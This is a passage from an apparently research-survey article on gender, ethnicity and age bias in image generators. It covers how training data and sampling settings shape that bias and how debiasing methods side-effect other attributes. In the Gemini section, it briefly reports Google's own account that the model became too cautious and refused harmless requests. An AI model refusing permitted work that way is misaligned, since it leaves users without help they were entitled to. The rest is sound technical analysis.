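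The improvement could also come from extra training on submarines rather than from balance itself. Balancing the set raised the share of submarine pictures from 1% to half. Because the researchers trained the model for the same 20,000 steps each time, it trained on submarines about 50 times as often with the balanced set. Under either explanation, adding pictures in the same proportions would be a poor remedy.

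*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* supports the idea that the amount of training matters. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small models on simple shapes, leaving out some combinations of shape, colour and size. The models learned to produce missing combinations, but needed considerably more training when the individual attributes were rare. A combination is correct only if every attribute is correct, so a model that gets each of three attributes right 80% of the time gets all three right only 51% of the time, if the errors are independent.

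Okawa and colleagues warn against applying these results directly to large models. But they also show Stable Diffusion 2.1 failing to draw pandas in unusual colours. The colour word changed the background or lighting instead of the panda.

Ni and colleagues report that even the strongest newer models still struggle with prompts like "a thorny dolphin", often producing an ordinary dolphin. They attribute this to "prior dominance", in which an object's usual appearance suppresses an unusual attribute, but they did not train models to test that explanation.

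Most of this evidence concerns objects, and the failures are omissions, such as drawing only a piano when the prompt asks for a piano and a submarine. The athlete effect is different because an image of a man still satisfies a prompt for a South Asian athlete. The experiments on objects explain why a model might fail to draw "a South Asian sportswoman", but they are less informative about which gender it will choose when the prompt leaves gender open.

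### How guidance sharpens a skew

Many image models strengthen the effect of the prompt through classifier-free guidance. At each step of noise removal, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampling program exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = s(x | ∅) + γ · [s(x | prompt) − s(x | ∅)]

Here *x* is the noisy image, ∅ is an empty prompt, *s* is the network's estimate of the change that would most quickly make the image more probable, and γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1 the result is the prediction with the prompt. Higher values make the image follow the prompt more closely but usually reduce variety.

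In an idealised case, this amounts to drawing images from a sharpened distribution:

p_guided(image | prompt) ∝ p(image) · [p(image | prompt) / p(image)]^γ

Suppose the empty prompt gives men and women equally often, and the text prompt changes only that split, to 65% men. At a strength of 3, the relative weight of men is 0.5 × (0.65 / 0.5)³, or 1.10, and that of women is 0.5 × (0.35 / 0.5)³, or 0.17. Men therefore make up 1.10 / 1.27 of the images, or about 86%.

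Guidance can also widen the gap between a neutral prompt and one that names an ethnicity. In the invented athlete example, the neutral prompt gave 55.5% men and the "South Asian" prompt gave 74%. With the same even base and a guidance strength of 3, these become 66% and 96%, so the gap grows from 18.5 points to about 30.

The base, which is the model's prediction for an empty prompt, matters as much as the prompt. Guidance exaggerates how the prompt differs from the base, so it does not always favour the majority. If the empty prompt gave 80% men, a prompt that gave 65% men without guidance would give only 29% with it. The base also depends on the training data. In the experiment with points on a plane, the prediction without a label leaned towards the larger cluster.

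Real sampling programs only approximate the sharpened distribution. At every step they combine predictions about noisy images, which is mathematically different from sharpening the distribution of clean images and then adding noise, so even a perfect network would not give exactly 86%. The network's predictions also contain errors, and the program follows those predictions only roughly because it takes a limited number of steps.

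Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) tested how much these settings matter in *How I Met Your Bias*, first released in December 2025. One of their models was trained on faces labelled young or old, and nearly all the young faces were female and nearly all the old ones male. Asking this model for an age is a simple case of naming one attribute and leaving gender open. Weak guidance made the link between age and gender weaker than in the training data, and strong guidance made it stronger. They found the same pattern with coloured digits.

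The main experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1 varied the number of steps instead of the guidance strength. With the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and generally rose with the number of steps. The share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The highest step counts had the fewest images, but even the 673 images at the largest count give a margin of error of only about one percentage point. A score for image quality soon stopped improving as the steps increased, while the share of men kept rising.

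The researchers think that errors from using few sampling steps push some images away from the most typical result, but they did not test this directly. Their experiments do show that the same trained model can reduce or exaggerate a bias depending on how it is run. When a study finds that a model amplifies bias, part of the effect may therefore come from the sampling settings.

### Data or model?

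Comparing a model's images with its training data may show how much the model adds. *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* compares 88,714 images from LAION-5B with 10,000 that Stable Diffusion XL produced for the prompt "a photo of a person".

| | LAION-5B sample | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Men | about 50% | 65% |
| White people | 63% | 47% |

The study concludes that the training data cannot fully explain the model's biases. But the two differences point in opposite directions. If the model simply exaggerated every majority, the share of White people would have risen instead of falling by 16 points. The study also assumes that the model was trained on LAION-5B, and a different or more heavily filtered dataset could have had a different demographic mix.

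The even gender split is uncertain too. In Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' sample of LAION-5B, one classifier labelled about 59% of the faces as male and another more than 70%. The model would have added only about 6 points to the male share if it started from the first figure, and none if it started from the second. These comparisons are rough because the samples and classifiers differ, whereas the Stable Diffusion XL study used the same classifier for both sets of images.

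The differences in caption wording that Seshadri and colleagues found could also affect this comparison. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of men and women, and its captions omit gender for 70% of the men and 32% of the women, the rates they found for mechanics. Men would then make up 69% of the images whose captions don't mention gender. A model that reproduced that share exactly when prompted with "a photo of a person" would seem to add 19 points of bias. Mechanics are an extreme case, but wording alone could produce a gap as large as the one for Stable Diffusion XL.

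Caption wording does not explain the fall in the share of White people as easily. Captions seem to mention ethnicity mostly for people who are not White, so images whose captions omit it should have a higher share of White people than the collection as a whole, but the model's images had a lower share.

For occupations, excluding captions that stated a gender cut the apparent amplification from 12.57 percentage points to 8.66. Choosing the captions most similar to the prompts instead cut it to 6.76, and matching captions to prompts in both ways cut it to 4.35. The amplification that remained after both changes varied by prompt. It was 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" someone in a given job, which is hard to dismiss, but 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" someone in the same job, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

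Their method may understate the model's contribution, because it leaves out occupations whose majority gender differs between the training data and the generated images. Girrbach and colleagues found many such reversals in their own test. The comparison also cannot separate the backbone's effect from that of CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on a different, private dataset.

Guidance could account for some of the remaining gap. A short prompt doesn't specify gender, so guidance can exaggerate the model's existing skew. A detailed training caption often indicates gender through names, clothes or activities, which leaves guidance little to change. This would fit Seshadri and colleagues' finding that amplification was much smaller when they used training captions as prompts, but their comparisons do not isolate the effect of guidance.

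Caption wording therefore explains much of the apparent amplification of gender bias in early versions of Stable Diffusion, but probably not all of it. These comparisons did not cover combinations of attributes, so it is unknown whether the same holds for gender within an ethnic group.

### Training a model without a combination

Training models on deliberately altered data gives better evidence of cause and effect. Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti did this with celebrity faces in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025). They removed every blonde woman from the training data but kept blond men and non-blonde women. All the remaining blond people were men, so the model learned to associate "blond" with male features. When the researchers asked for blonde women, some of the women in the images had beards. Images from a model trained on all the combinations scored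 96.58 for how well they matched the requested attributes, compared with 41.33 for the model trained without blonde women.

This is the clearest demonstration that a gap in the data can make a model produce one attribute along with another. But the researchers generated the images by combining separate predictions for hair colour and gender, which makes wrong associations more damaging than they might be with an ordinary prompt. They also showed that the outcome depends on the training method as well as the data. When they changed the method to discourage links between hair colour and gender, the score rose to 85.43, even though the same combination was still missing from the data.

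*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports a similar experiment with no smiling women in the training data. After two million training steps, the model's attempts to generate smiling women were still biased towards the combinations in its training data. Both experiments used faces only 64 pixels wide and removed a combination completely, whereas web collections usually contain at least a few examples.

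The closest experiment with ethnicity uses chest X-rays. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) removed eight combinations of age, sex and race from one set of training data and eight others from a second. They compared a model that reads these attributes as part of the text prompt with one that encodes each attribute separately. Separate encoding produced images closer to real X-rays for all 16 missing groups. This suggests that the way a model represents attributes affects how well it generates combinations missing from its training data. But the researchers specified age, sex and race every time, so the results don't show what happens to an attribute the prompt leaves open.

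Researchers could test this directly by training several copies of a text-to-image model on datasets that differ only in how many South Asian sportswomen they contain, such as none, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The total numbers of women, South Asian people and athletes would have to stay the same, as would the caption style. The researchers would then prompt each copy for "a South Asian athlete" and count the women in the images. Searches of arXiv, the main archive for AI preprints, found no such experiment for any combination of gender and ethnicity, though one may exist elsewhere.

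## Why balancing one attribute can unbalance another

Most people who use an image model can't retrain it on more varied images, so they correct the trained model instead, often one attribute at a time. Single-attribute debiasing changes how often the model depicts each category of one attribute, such as each ethnicity, without controlling the other attributes. If the model links ethnicity to gender or age, changing the proportions of ethnicities also changes the proportions of genders or ages.

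### How ITI-GEN balances an attribute

Shukla and colleagues checked their predictions with ITI-GEN, a correction that adds learned tokens to the prompt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed it partly for attributes that are hard to put into words, such as fine differences in skin tone.

The method needs only a few dozen reference photographs for each category. To balance gender, for example, it uses one set of photographs of men and one of women. CLIP converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists within each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that represents the visual difference between the two sets.

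The program then adds three new tokens to the end of the prompt for each gender. These tokens are adjustable lists of numbers, not words. The program adjusts them until the difference between the two encoded prompts points the same way as the difference between the photographs, by minimising

loss = 1 − cos(image direction, prompt direction).

When the two directions are the same, their cosine is 1 and the loss is 0. A second penalty keeps the new prompts close in meaning to the original. The image model does not change. To get a balanced set, the user generates equal numbers of images with each version of the prompt.

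ITI-GEN works well for the attribute it targets. Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues (2024) repeated many of the original experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"*. When they asked in ordinary words for equal numbers of people with and without glasses, about 91% of the faces wore glasses, judging by their score. Mentioning glasses to exclude them tends to make them appear. When they used ITI-GEN and labelled the images by hand, they found an exactly even split.

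But the reference photographs can bring other attributes with them. Suppose a user wants to balance ethnicity, and 85% of the South Asian people in the photographs are men, compared with 50% of the White people. Let *v* be the difference in CLIP's numbers between a man and a woman, and suppose it is the same in both groups. Then

South Asian average − White average = ethnic difference + (0.85 − 0.50) · *v*.

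The tokens would learn about a third of the difference between men and women along with the difference in ethnicity.

ITI-GEN needs only a separate set of photographs for each attribute, not one collection balanced across every combination of attributes, and Zhang and colleagues list this as an advantage. It makes the photographs easier to find, but the photographs for one attribute may also differ in others. When Gallo Fernández and colleagues balanced age, the tokens seemed to carry over hair colour, clothing style and skin tone from the photographs. The method also could not separate gender from baldness, presumably because most of the bald people in its photographs were men.

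Perfectly balanced photographs would not remove the problem, because a prompt with a "South Asian" token still leaves gender to the image model.

### How often other attributes get worse

Shukla and colleagues used ITI-GEN to correct Stable Diffusion 1.4 for each of their eight attributes, one at a time, across 26 occupations. In 29.4% of cases, another attribute moved further from equal shares.

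The percentage covers all pairs of a corrected attribute and an affected one. The researchers don't give the number of pairs, but pairing each of eight attributes with the other seven, for each of 26 occupations, would make 1,456. About 428 of those would have got worse.

The researchers counted every negative Intersectional Sensitivity score as a worsening, however small. If correcting one attribute had no effect on the others, about half of the nonzero scores would still be negative by chance, provided the image sets before and after were the same size. The 29.4% rate is therefore weak evidence that corrections often do serious harm. Corrections may even help other attributes more often than they hurt them, but the rate doesn't show that the remaining 70.6% improved, since some attributes may not have changed at all. For example, a model that almost never depicts a visible disability could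 go on depicting none. Generating a second set of images from the neutral prompt would show how many negative scores to expect from chance.

The study does not list the pairs that got worse most often. Shukla and colleagues came closest in the March 2025 version, where they named, for each of seven occupations, an attribute that other attributes often affected and the one that affected the most others.

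| Occupation | Often affected by other attributes | Affected the most other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Gender | Age |
| Scientist | Clothing | Ethnicity |
| Doctor | Age | Disability |
| Librarian | Emotion | Age |
| Nurse | Age | Disability |
| Chef | Body type | Ethnicity |
| Politician | Emotion | Disability |

Overall, gender was the most affected attribute, and age affected the others most. These rankings count both improvements and declines in the balance of other attributes, so they show where a correction is likely to have side effects but not whether those effects are harmful.

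Naming a race to correct a racial imbalance can create a gender imbalance. Luo, Huang and colleagues (*BiasIG*, 2026) prompted SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL released in 2023, for pictures of a tennis player. Women made up 51% of the players when the prompt named no race, 56% when it named White players, 40% for Black players, 35% for East Asian players and 22% for South Asian players. The decimals in the published figures suggest about 320 images per prompt, which would give a margin of error of about 5 points.

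A developer who balanced race by using these four prompts equally often would get, on average, 38% women and 62% men instead of an almost even split. Luo and colleagues warn that any correction that adds demographic words to prompts carries this risk. They think the training data probably contained too few South Asian sportswomen, but they did not examine it.

Overall, the three existing corrections they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought the gender, race and age of the people in its images closer to population statistics. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the uncorrected model scored 86.6 and the corrected versions scored between 89.2 and 93.4. A correction can therefore improve the average over thousands of prompts and still make the results for some prompts worse.

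### Corrections that overshoot

ITI-GEN sets the proportions of the attribute it corrects. Other methods push the model away from an over-represented group without specifying how far. Kupssinskü, Bochernitsan and colleagues (2025), in *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models*, tested one such method, DeCoDi, on Stable Diffusion XL. The user writes a description of the over-represented group. After the first few steps of noise removal, DeCoDi predicts how the image would develop if it followed that description, and steers the image in the opposite direction.

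The researchers corrected gender for nurses, age for CEOs and ethnicity for firefighters. For each occupation, two people labelled 200 images from the original model and 200 from the corrected one. The table shows the combined labels.

| Occupation (attribute corrected) | Women | White people | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (gender) | 99.5% → 13.0% | 77.8% → 54.5% | 71.8% → 9.8% |
| CEO (age) | 0.5% → 3.5% | 94.0% → 52.8% | 1.3% → 87.5% |
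| Firefighter (ethnicity) | 1.3% → 0.5% | 88.5% → 11.3% | 68.5% → 26.5% |

Each of the three corrections greatly changed at least one other attribute. Some of these changes were improvements, such as the wider range of ethnicities among the CEOs. But the correction meant to balance the CEOs' ages made them less even. Most of the original CEOs were elderly or middle-aged, and nearly all those in the corrected images were young.

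Kupssinskü and colleagues also count the firefighters' ages as an improvement, but that depends on the measure. The share of middle-aged firefighters rose from 31.5% to 72.8%, while the share of elderly ones stayed below 1%. Making the three age groups equal would require moving 35% of the original firefighters to a different group, compared with 39% of the corrected ones, so by this count the correction made age slightly less even. By Wasserstein distance, age became more even, because that measure also counts how many steps each firefighter has to move, and "middle-aged" is only one step from either "young" or "elderly".

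The researchers suspect that attribute entanglement inside the model causes the side effects. For the nurses, at least part of the change has a simpler explanation. The program steered away from a description that included the words "young female", so it steered away from youth as well as femininity. Someone who writes a long description of a stereotype is likely to include several attributes without meaning to correct them all.

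The labels for some attributes are also uncertain. The two annotators agreed on the ages of only about half the original CEOs. They agreed on the ethnicity of 96% of the original firefighters but only 74% of the corrected ones, possibly because the correction produced faces with mixed features. Gender labels were more reliable, so the overshoot for nurses is clear.

Side effects can extend beyond the person in the picture. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows images for the prompt "face of successful man with his house" in which two earlier correction methods changed the house as well as the man's race. This could introduce a new bias, for example if the model gave men of one race smaller houses. The researchers use these images to introduce their own method, so the images show that such changes happen but not how often.

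### When asking for racial variety balances gender

In some cases a request to vary one attribute seems to balance another. The best-known example comes from *DebiasPI*, which tested DALL-E 3 on 200 invented headlines about people who rose from hardship to success. The method has the model choose an attribute from a list for each picture and keeps count. Once the model has depicted a group often enough, the program instructs it to stop choosing that group.

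The method could balance race or gender exactly when counting was on. The results were more surprising when the researchers turned counting off and relied on the wording of the request.

| Request | Share of men |
|---|---|
| No attributes mentioned | 98.5% |
| Choose from two genders | 71% |
| Use both genders equally | 56% |
| Choose from nine races | 54% |
| Use all nine races equally | 52% |

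A list of races produced a more even gender split than a list of genders did. The 17-point difference is larger than its margin of error of about 9 points, so it is probably not due to chance. The differences among the last three rows easily could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that DALL-E 3 received a list of races and instructions to choose from it, rather than the word "South Asian" in a fixed prompt, the format used with Stable Diffusion in most of the experiments above. A system that can follow such instructions may treat the list as a request for variety in general. If so, the result shows how that system interprets requests and is weak evidence of how its image model links race to gender.

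The list of races may also not explain the whole fall from 98.5% to 54%, because the researchers changed other parts of the prompt. Their first prompts with lists often produced two-panel pictures of a person before and after success, so in later runs they asked for a single person facing forward in the style of a photograph. They also had the model process five headlines at a time, which may have helped it vary the people within each batch. They report no results for the new format without a list, so the effects of the format and the list can't be separated.

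In the same study, a run of 50 images balanced nine races, but all the faces had medium-brown skin. The researchers describe this as a loss of diversity, but they compared it with a run whose prompt specified five skin tones. The original images, in which 90% of the men were White, may not have had more varied skin tones. Software measured skin tone by averaging the colour of each face, so shadows and warm lighting could also have made pale skin look darker. The result is good evidence that racial variety doesn't guarantee a wide range of skin tones, but it only weakly supports the claim that balancing race narrowed the range.

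The racial mix was also less even when the prompt listed both genders and nine races than when it listed the races alone. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, used here to measure distance from equal shares, rose from 0.02 to 0.06. Neither mix was even, since 200 images with races chosen at random with equal probability would typically score below 0.01. Each figure comes from a single run, however, so the results don't show how much the scores vary between runs.

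Newer models also differ in how they respond to requests for less bias. When Choi and colleagues tested images of everyday objects, such requests made the objects for different demographic groups more alike. With GPT Image-1 and Qwen, the requests also made the objects within each group less varied, so the models mostly replaced one default with another. With Flux.2 Pro, the objects within each group became more varied. These results do not cover people, but they suggest that a side effect in one current model may not appear in another.

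### How other words in a prompt defeat a correction

A correction that works for "an assistant" may fail for "an assistant wearing a pink hat". Suppose a developer has corrected a model so that half of its assistants are women, and pink hats are four times as common on the women as on the men. Asking for a pink hat then gives

(0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80% women.

The correction still works for assistants in general, but the user has asked for a subset with a different gender mix. The same problem occurs in the athlete example, except that the subset there is defined by ethnicity instead of by a hat.

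In *How Bias Binds*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Li, Chang and Chen tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 200 images for each of 36 occupations, first with plain prompts and then with clothes or accessories added. They compared the uncorrected model with three existing corrections and one of their own. The scores below measure how far the gender mix is from an even split, so 0 is best.

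| Correction | CEO, plain prompt | CEO, words added | All occupations, plain prompt | All occupations, words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| SelfDisc | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DGDebias | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For CEOs, the extra words undid most of DGDebias's reduction in bias. The effect on the average across all occupations was smaller, because SelfDisc and DGDebias hardly reduced that average even with plain prompts. The extra words also left the uncorrected model's average unchanged, increasing the bias for some occupations and reducing it for others, such as nurses, whose score fell from 0.97 to 0.63.

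FairQueue, which builds on learned tokens like those of ITI-GEN, stayed balanced in both tests, but its images often didn't show what the prompt asked for. On a 0-to-1 scale of how well images matched the prompt, it scored 0.45 when the prompts included extra words, compared with 0.63 for the uncorrected model. Li and colleagues found that many of the doctors in its images looked just like the assistants. An even gender split can be of little use if the people no longer appear to have the right job.

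The effect of an added object depended on the occupation. A scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while a briefcase made the images of secretaries more balanced. Green hats increased the bias for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards. A developer would therefore struggle to fix the problem with one adjustment for each object.

Li and colleagues trace the problem to the text encoder. In CLIP, the embedding (numerical representation) of "pink" was close to those of images of women, while that of "hat" was closer to those of images of men. Their correction removes the gendered part of such words, then adds some of it back during noise removal if the image leans too far towards one gender. Removing too much can change the person's gender or remove the person entirely. When they took the part associated with "woman" out of either "an assistant" or "a pink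 hat", the model produced a man. When they took it out of both, the model produced a hat and no person, probably because the embedding of "woman" also helps to indicate that the picture should contain a person.

CLIP's associations could also bias the measurements, because the researchers used CLIP to label each figure as a man or a woman. If CLIP associates pink with women, it may label some men in pink hats as women, which would make a correction look less successful than it was. Checking a sample of the labels by eye would show how much this matters.

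### Which proportions should a correction aim for?

A change in the gender mix may be accurate. Perhaps most South Asian tennis players are men, in which case 22% women could be close to the true share and an even split would be misleading. If so, a racially balanced set of players should contain fewer women than a mostly White one.

This objection is reasonable, but it depends on the share of women among South Asian tennis players, which Luo and colleagues don't report. The share of women in tennis as a whole doesn't settle it, and training data is a poor substitute because it also reflects which players photographers choose and what people write in captions. Without the actual figure, it is impossible to know whether the model is accurate, exaggerates a real difference or invents one.

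Whether a correction counts as a success can depend on the target. When Shukla and colleagues changed the target from equal shares to the shares in 48 photographs from Google Images, the clothing score for Kandinsky's images of programmers fell from +0.88 to −0.79. Those scores are consistent with more than 90% of the programmers wearing informal clothes in both the photographs and Kandinsky's original images.

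In this example, the correction affects the attribute it corrects, not a second one, but the same reversal could happen to gender when a developer balances race. The 48 search results also aren't a survey of programmers, because they depend on how the search engine selects pictures, and many may be stock photographs of models posing as programmers.

Supporters of equal shares can argue that past exclusion should not determine who appears in new pictures. If few women have worked as engineers, a model that copies this ratio may help maintain the impression that engineering is for men. Equal shares also require no population data, which is often unavailable for combinations of attributes.

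However, "equal" depends on how researchers divide people into groups. South Asian people and White people would each make up a quarter of the images with Luo and colleagues' four racial categories, a sixth with Shukla and colleagues' six, and a ninth with the nine in *DebiasPI*. None of these shares is obviously the fair one, and splitting a category in two doubles its members' combined share relative to each of the other categories.

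Real-world shares avoid this problem and suit pictures meant to inform. Someone illustrating an article about the nursing workforce would mislead readers by making half the nurses men. The difficulty is choosing which population to match. Luo and colleagues use world population figures for general prompts and American labour statistics for occupations. They cite evidence that the gender and age mix of occupations is broadly stable across developed economies, but call their targets practical proxies, not universal standards of fairness. A user in India may have good reason to want a different mix.

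Letting users choose the target handles both situations, since a newspaper editor and an advertiser may want different things from the same prompt. *DebiasPI* shows that this is feasible in simple cases. A request for 90% women produced exactly that, 45 out of 50. A request for 90% White people produced only 40 out of 50, although the paper describes the target as met.

Even when users can choose the proportions, many will type a short prompt without thinking about them, so the developer has to choose a default, even if that means leaving the model uncorrected. Equal shares seem easier to defend for a generic picture of "an engineer", which makes no claim about the workforce, than for a picture that illustrates a statistic. But reasonable people can disagree about this, and measuring the model more carefully won't settle it.

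Researchers can make their results useful to both sides by publishing the proportions before and after a correction, along with any score. Readers who know that the share of women fell from 51% to 38% can compare both numbers with whatever target they think is right, but if they see only a negative score, they have to accept the researchers' target.

### Google's pause of Gemini's pictures of people

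In February 2024, a correction by Google failed much more publicly. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reported that the company had paused image generation in its Gemini app after the app misleadingly depicted the race of historical figures. Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke".

The next day, Google's senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning did not allow for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, such as those that name a particular kind of person or a historical setting. The model had also become too cautious and refused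 some harmless requests. Google paused only the generation of images of people while it worked on a new version.

Raghavan does not explain how the tuning worked, so we can't tell from his account which part of the system failed. He does describe a correction that overrode the context. A varied mix of ethnicities may be a good target for "football players" and a bad one for a specific historical group, but Gemini applied it to both. The reverse happens in the pink hat example, where the context overrides the correction.

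Gemini's error with historical figures differs from a shift in which naming one attribute changes another. The error was in race, the attribute that Google had tried to diversify, and it could have happened even if race had no connection to gender or age in Gemini's images. The South Asian tennis players had the ethnicity that the prompt requested, but their gender, which the prompt left open, changed unexpectedly. A correction that recognised when to leave race alone would have prevented Gemini's error, but it would not keep the share of women steady when a user asks for South Asian tennis players.

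## Methods that correct several attributes together

To keep the share of women steady when a user asks for South Asian tennis players, a correction has to control combinations of attributes, not just the total for each one. Joint debiasing methods try to do this by changing the prompt, the cross-attention layers that carry the prompt into the image, or the model's weights through further training. Researchers tested all the methods below on image generators released between 2022 and 2024, so the figures describe older models.

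### Choosing a combination before generation

The most direct approach is to choose a value for every attribute the prompt leaves open before the image model starts. *FairT2I* (Sakurai and Sato, 2025) first uses a large language model to list the attributes that an image generator is likely to fill in from stereotypes, along with the possible values of each. For "a portrait photo of a computer programmer", the language model might list three genders, seven ethnic groups and three age bands. A program then picks one value from each list at random and adds it to the prompt, for example as "gender: non-binary". It draws a new combination for each picture.

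In effect, the program replaces the model's mix of attribute combinations with probabilities that the developer chooses. If the program draws gender and ethnicity independently, and the images match both words, the share of women will be the same in every ethnic group.

Sakurai and Sato describe a setting called temperature (*T*) that moves the probabilities from real-world shares towards equal ones as it rises. The program raises each group's real share to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 90% of chief executives are men, a temperature of 1 keeps the figure at 90%, a temperature of 2 gives 75%, and a very high temperature gives close to 50%. Their experiments used equal probabilities.

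Twenty people rated sets of nine images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. For occupations, the average diversity score rose from 2.79 to 3.92 when GPT-4o listed the attributes, and to 3.75 when DeepSeek-V3 did. The score for following the prompt fell slightly, from 4.08 to 3.79 with GPT-4o and 3.93 with DeepSeek-V3, and image quality hardly changed.

The method depends heavily on the lists. GPT-4o listed three genders for 109 of 131 occupations. DeepSeek-V3 listed only "male" for 21 occupations and only "female" for 14, so a random draw from those lists always puts the same gender in the prompt. This may explain its results for nurses. At least 94% of them looked like women, about the same as with no correction, and about half matched the study's reference pictures of multiracial women. Sakurai and Sato call this overcorrection, but the method seems not to have corrected the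 gender imbalance at all.

The ethnic labels in this study are rough. The researchers labelled each image by its nearest matches among 1,620 generated portraits, and the labels included both "White" and "Caucasian". In the uncorrected images of chief executives, the share labelled "White men" rose from 35% with the five nearest matches to 70% with nine, while "Caucasian men" fell from 49% to 15%. The combined share stayed at about 85%, so the broad result is sound, but the finer labels mean little.

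Even with equal probabilities, random draws can leave a small set of pictures unbalanced. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had language models write four prompts together so that they could plan the whole set. With the original job prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced eight sets with no women and four with no men. After rewriting, the under-represented gender was missing from seven sets with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

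The share of non-white people in these pictures rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%, depending on the language model. Age balance improved less reliably. With Mistral's prompts, young people went from 46% to 61% of those shown, which left the age groups about as uneven as before. Each percentage is based on only about 60 people, so it is uncertain by roughly 13 points.

Peinl also found that Stable Diffusion XL, when prompted for a doctor in a wheelchair, tended to put the patient in the wheelchair instead. The language models altered detailed prompts that needed no correction, for example by removing the gun from "a soldier with a gun". They mostly handled historical prompts correctly, but Mistral made three of four kings of England female. Rewriting took about 20 seconds on the university's hardware, while generating four images took 14 seconds. Smaller language models took less than a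 second, but one of them kept adding "diverse representation" to prompts for pictures of a single person.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* describes a prompt rewriter that keeps whatever the user has specified. GPT-4 checks whether the prompt states a gender or race and adds a random value only for what is missing. A request for "a South Asian athlete" would keep its ethnicity and get a random gender. This is probably the simplest remedy for the athlete effect, though the published tests used occupation prompts that specified neither gender nor race.

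Smith and colleagues call prompt additions "a superficial patch rather than a cure" because the model keeps its old associations. This description is fair, but users see only the images, so the old associations matter most when they affect something the added words don't specify, such as clothes or the setting, or when an added word has no effect.

### Correcting the most useful attribute first

Writing a prompt for every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. Shukla and colleagues studied eight attributes with two to six values each, which would require 6,912 prompts for a single occupation. Their method, InterMit, uses the links between attributes so that it needs fewer corrections.

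InterMit lets the user choose which attributes to balance, set a target for each, and give them priority weights that add up to 1. It measures how far each attribute is from its target on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates the weighted average. If the average is above a threshold, set empirically at 0.35, InterMit looks up Intersectional Sensitivity scores in a table. For every attribute it could correct, it multiplies the predicted improvement in each chosen attribute by that attribute's weight and adds up the results. It corrects the attribute with the highest total, generates new images, and repeats the process until the average falls below the threshold.

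Suppose a user weights gender and age equally, and the starting distances are 0.6 for gender and 0.8 for age, which average 0.7. The sensitivity scores below are invented.

| Attribute corrected | Improvement in gender | Improvement in age | Weighted improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.6 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| Age | +0.1 | +0.7 | 0.40 |
| Ethnicity | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

InterMit would correct age first. If the predictions were right, the average would fall to 0.3 and the program would stop after one step. But the average can be good even when the result for one attribute is poor. Here the distance for gender would still be 0.5, which means that 75% of the people would share one gender.

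In the researchers' tests, InterMit balanced an attribute by rewriting prompts. To balance the setting and clothes of nurses, for example, it used equal numbers of images from four prompts, one for each combination of setting (indoors or outdoors) and dress (formal or informal). The researchers compared it with ITI-GEN, the correction that adds learned tokens, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation, they randomly chose two to five attributes and weighted them equally.

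InterMit left an average distance of 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. It took 2.38 steps on average, while ITI-GEN always corrected every chosen attribute, an average of 3.15. InterMit's images were also more likely to contain a person (99% against 92.8%). However, ITI-GEN normally handles no more than three attributes, and the researchers overrode this limit, so ITI-GEN would probably perform better in ordinary use than it did in this comparison.

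Taking fewer steps also may not reduce the work, because Shukla and colleagues recalculate the sensitivity table after each correction, which requires new images for every attribute value they might name. They needed 1,296 images to build the first table for one occupation. This work is easier to justify if a developer does it once for a common prompt than if a user has to wait for it.

The results for individual occupations show both of InterMit's weaknesses. For lawyers, the researchers set it to balance emotion and gender. It corrected only emotion and stopped at an average of 0.33, which could occur with perfectly balanced emotions and 83% of the lawyers sharing one gender. For chefs, it corrected both emotion and disability, but the average was still 0.69. A method that relies on prompts can't balance an attribute if the image model doesn't follow the words for it, and Stable Diffusion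 1.4 may not have followed phrases such as "on a wheelchair". Alternatively, the labelling model may have missed what those phrases added to the images.

InterMit's score also measures each attribute separately, so it can miss combinations of attributes that never appear in the images. In one example, correcting ethnicity alone brought the average for age and ethnicity below the threshold, but all the older people could still have belonged to one ethnic group.

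### Editing the attention layers

Prompt methods add words for the image model to follow. *MIST* (Yesiltepe, Akdemir and Yanardag, 2024) instead edits the cross-attention weights so that the original prompt produces a more balanced mix. It uses the marker that CLIP's text encoder places at the end of every prompt. Each token's numbers reflect everything before it, so the numbers for this marker summarise the whole prompt.

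For the prompts "a nurse" and "a female nurse", MIST calculates the difference Δ between the two end markers. It then adjusts *W*, the weights that turn tokens into the keys and values of cross-attention, to minimise

‖WΔ‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖².

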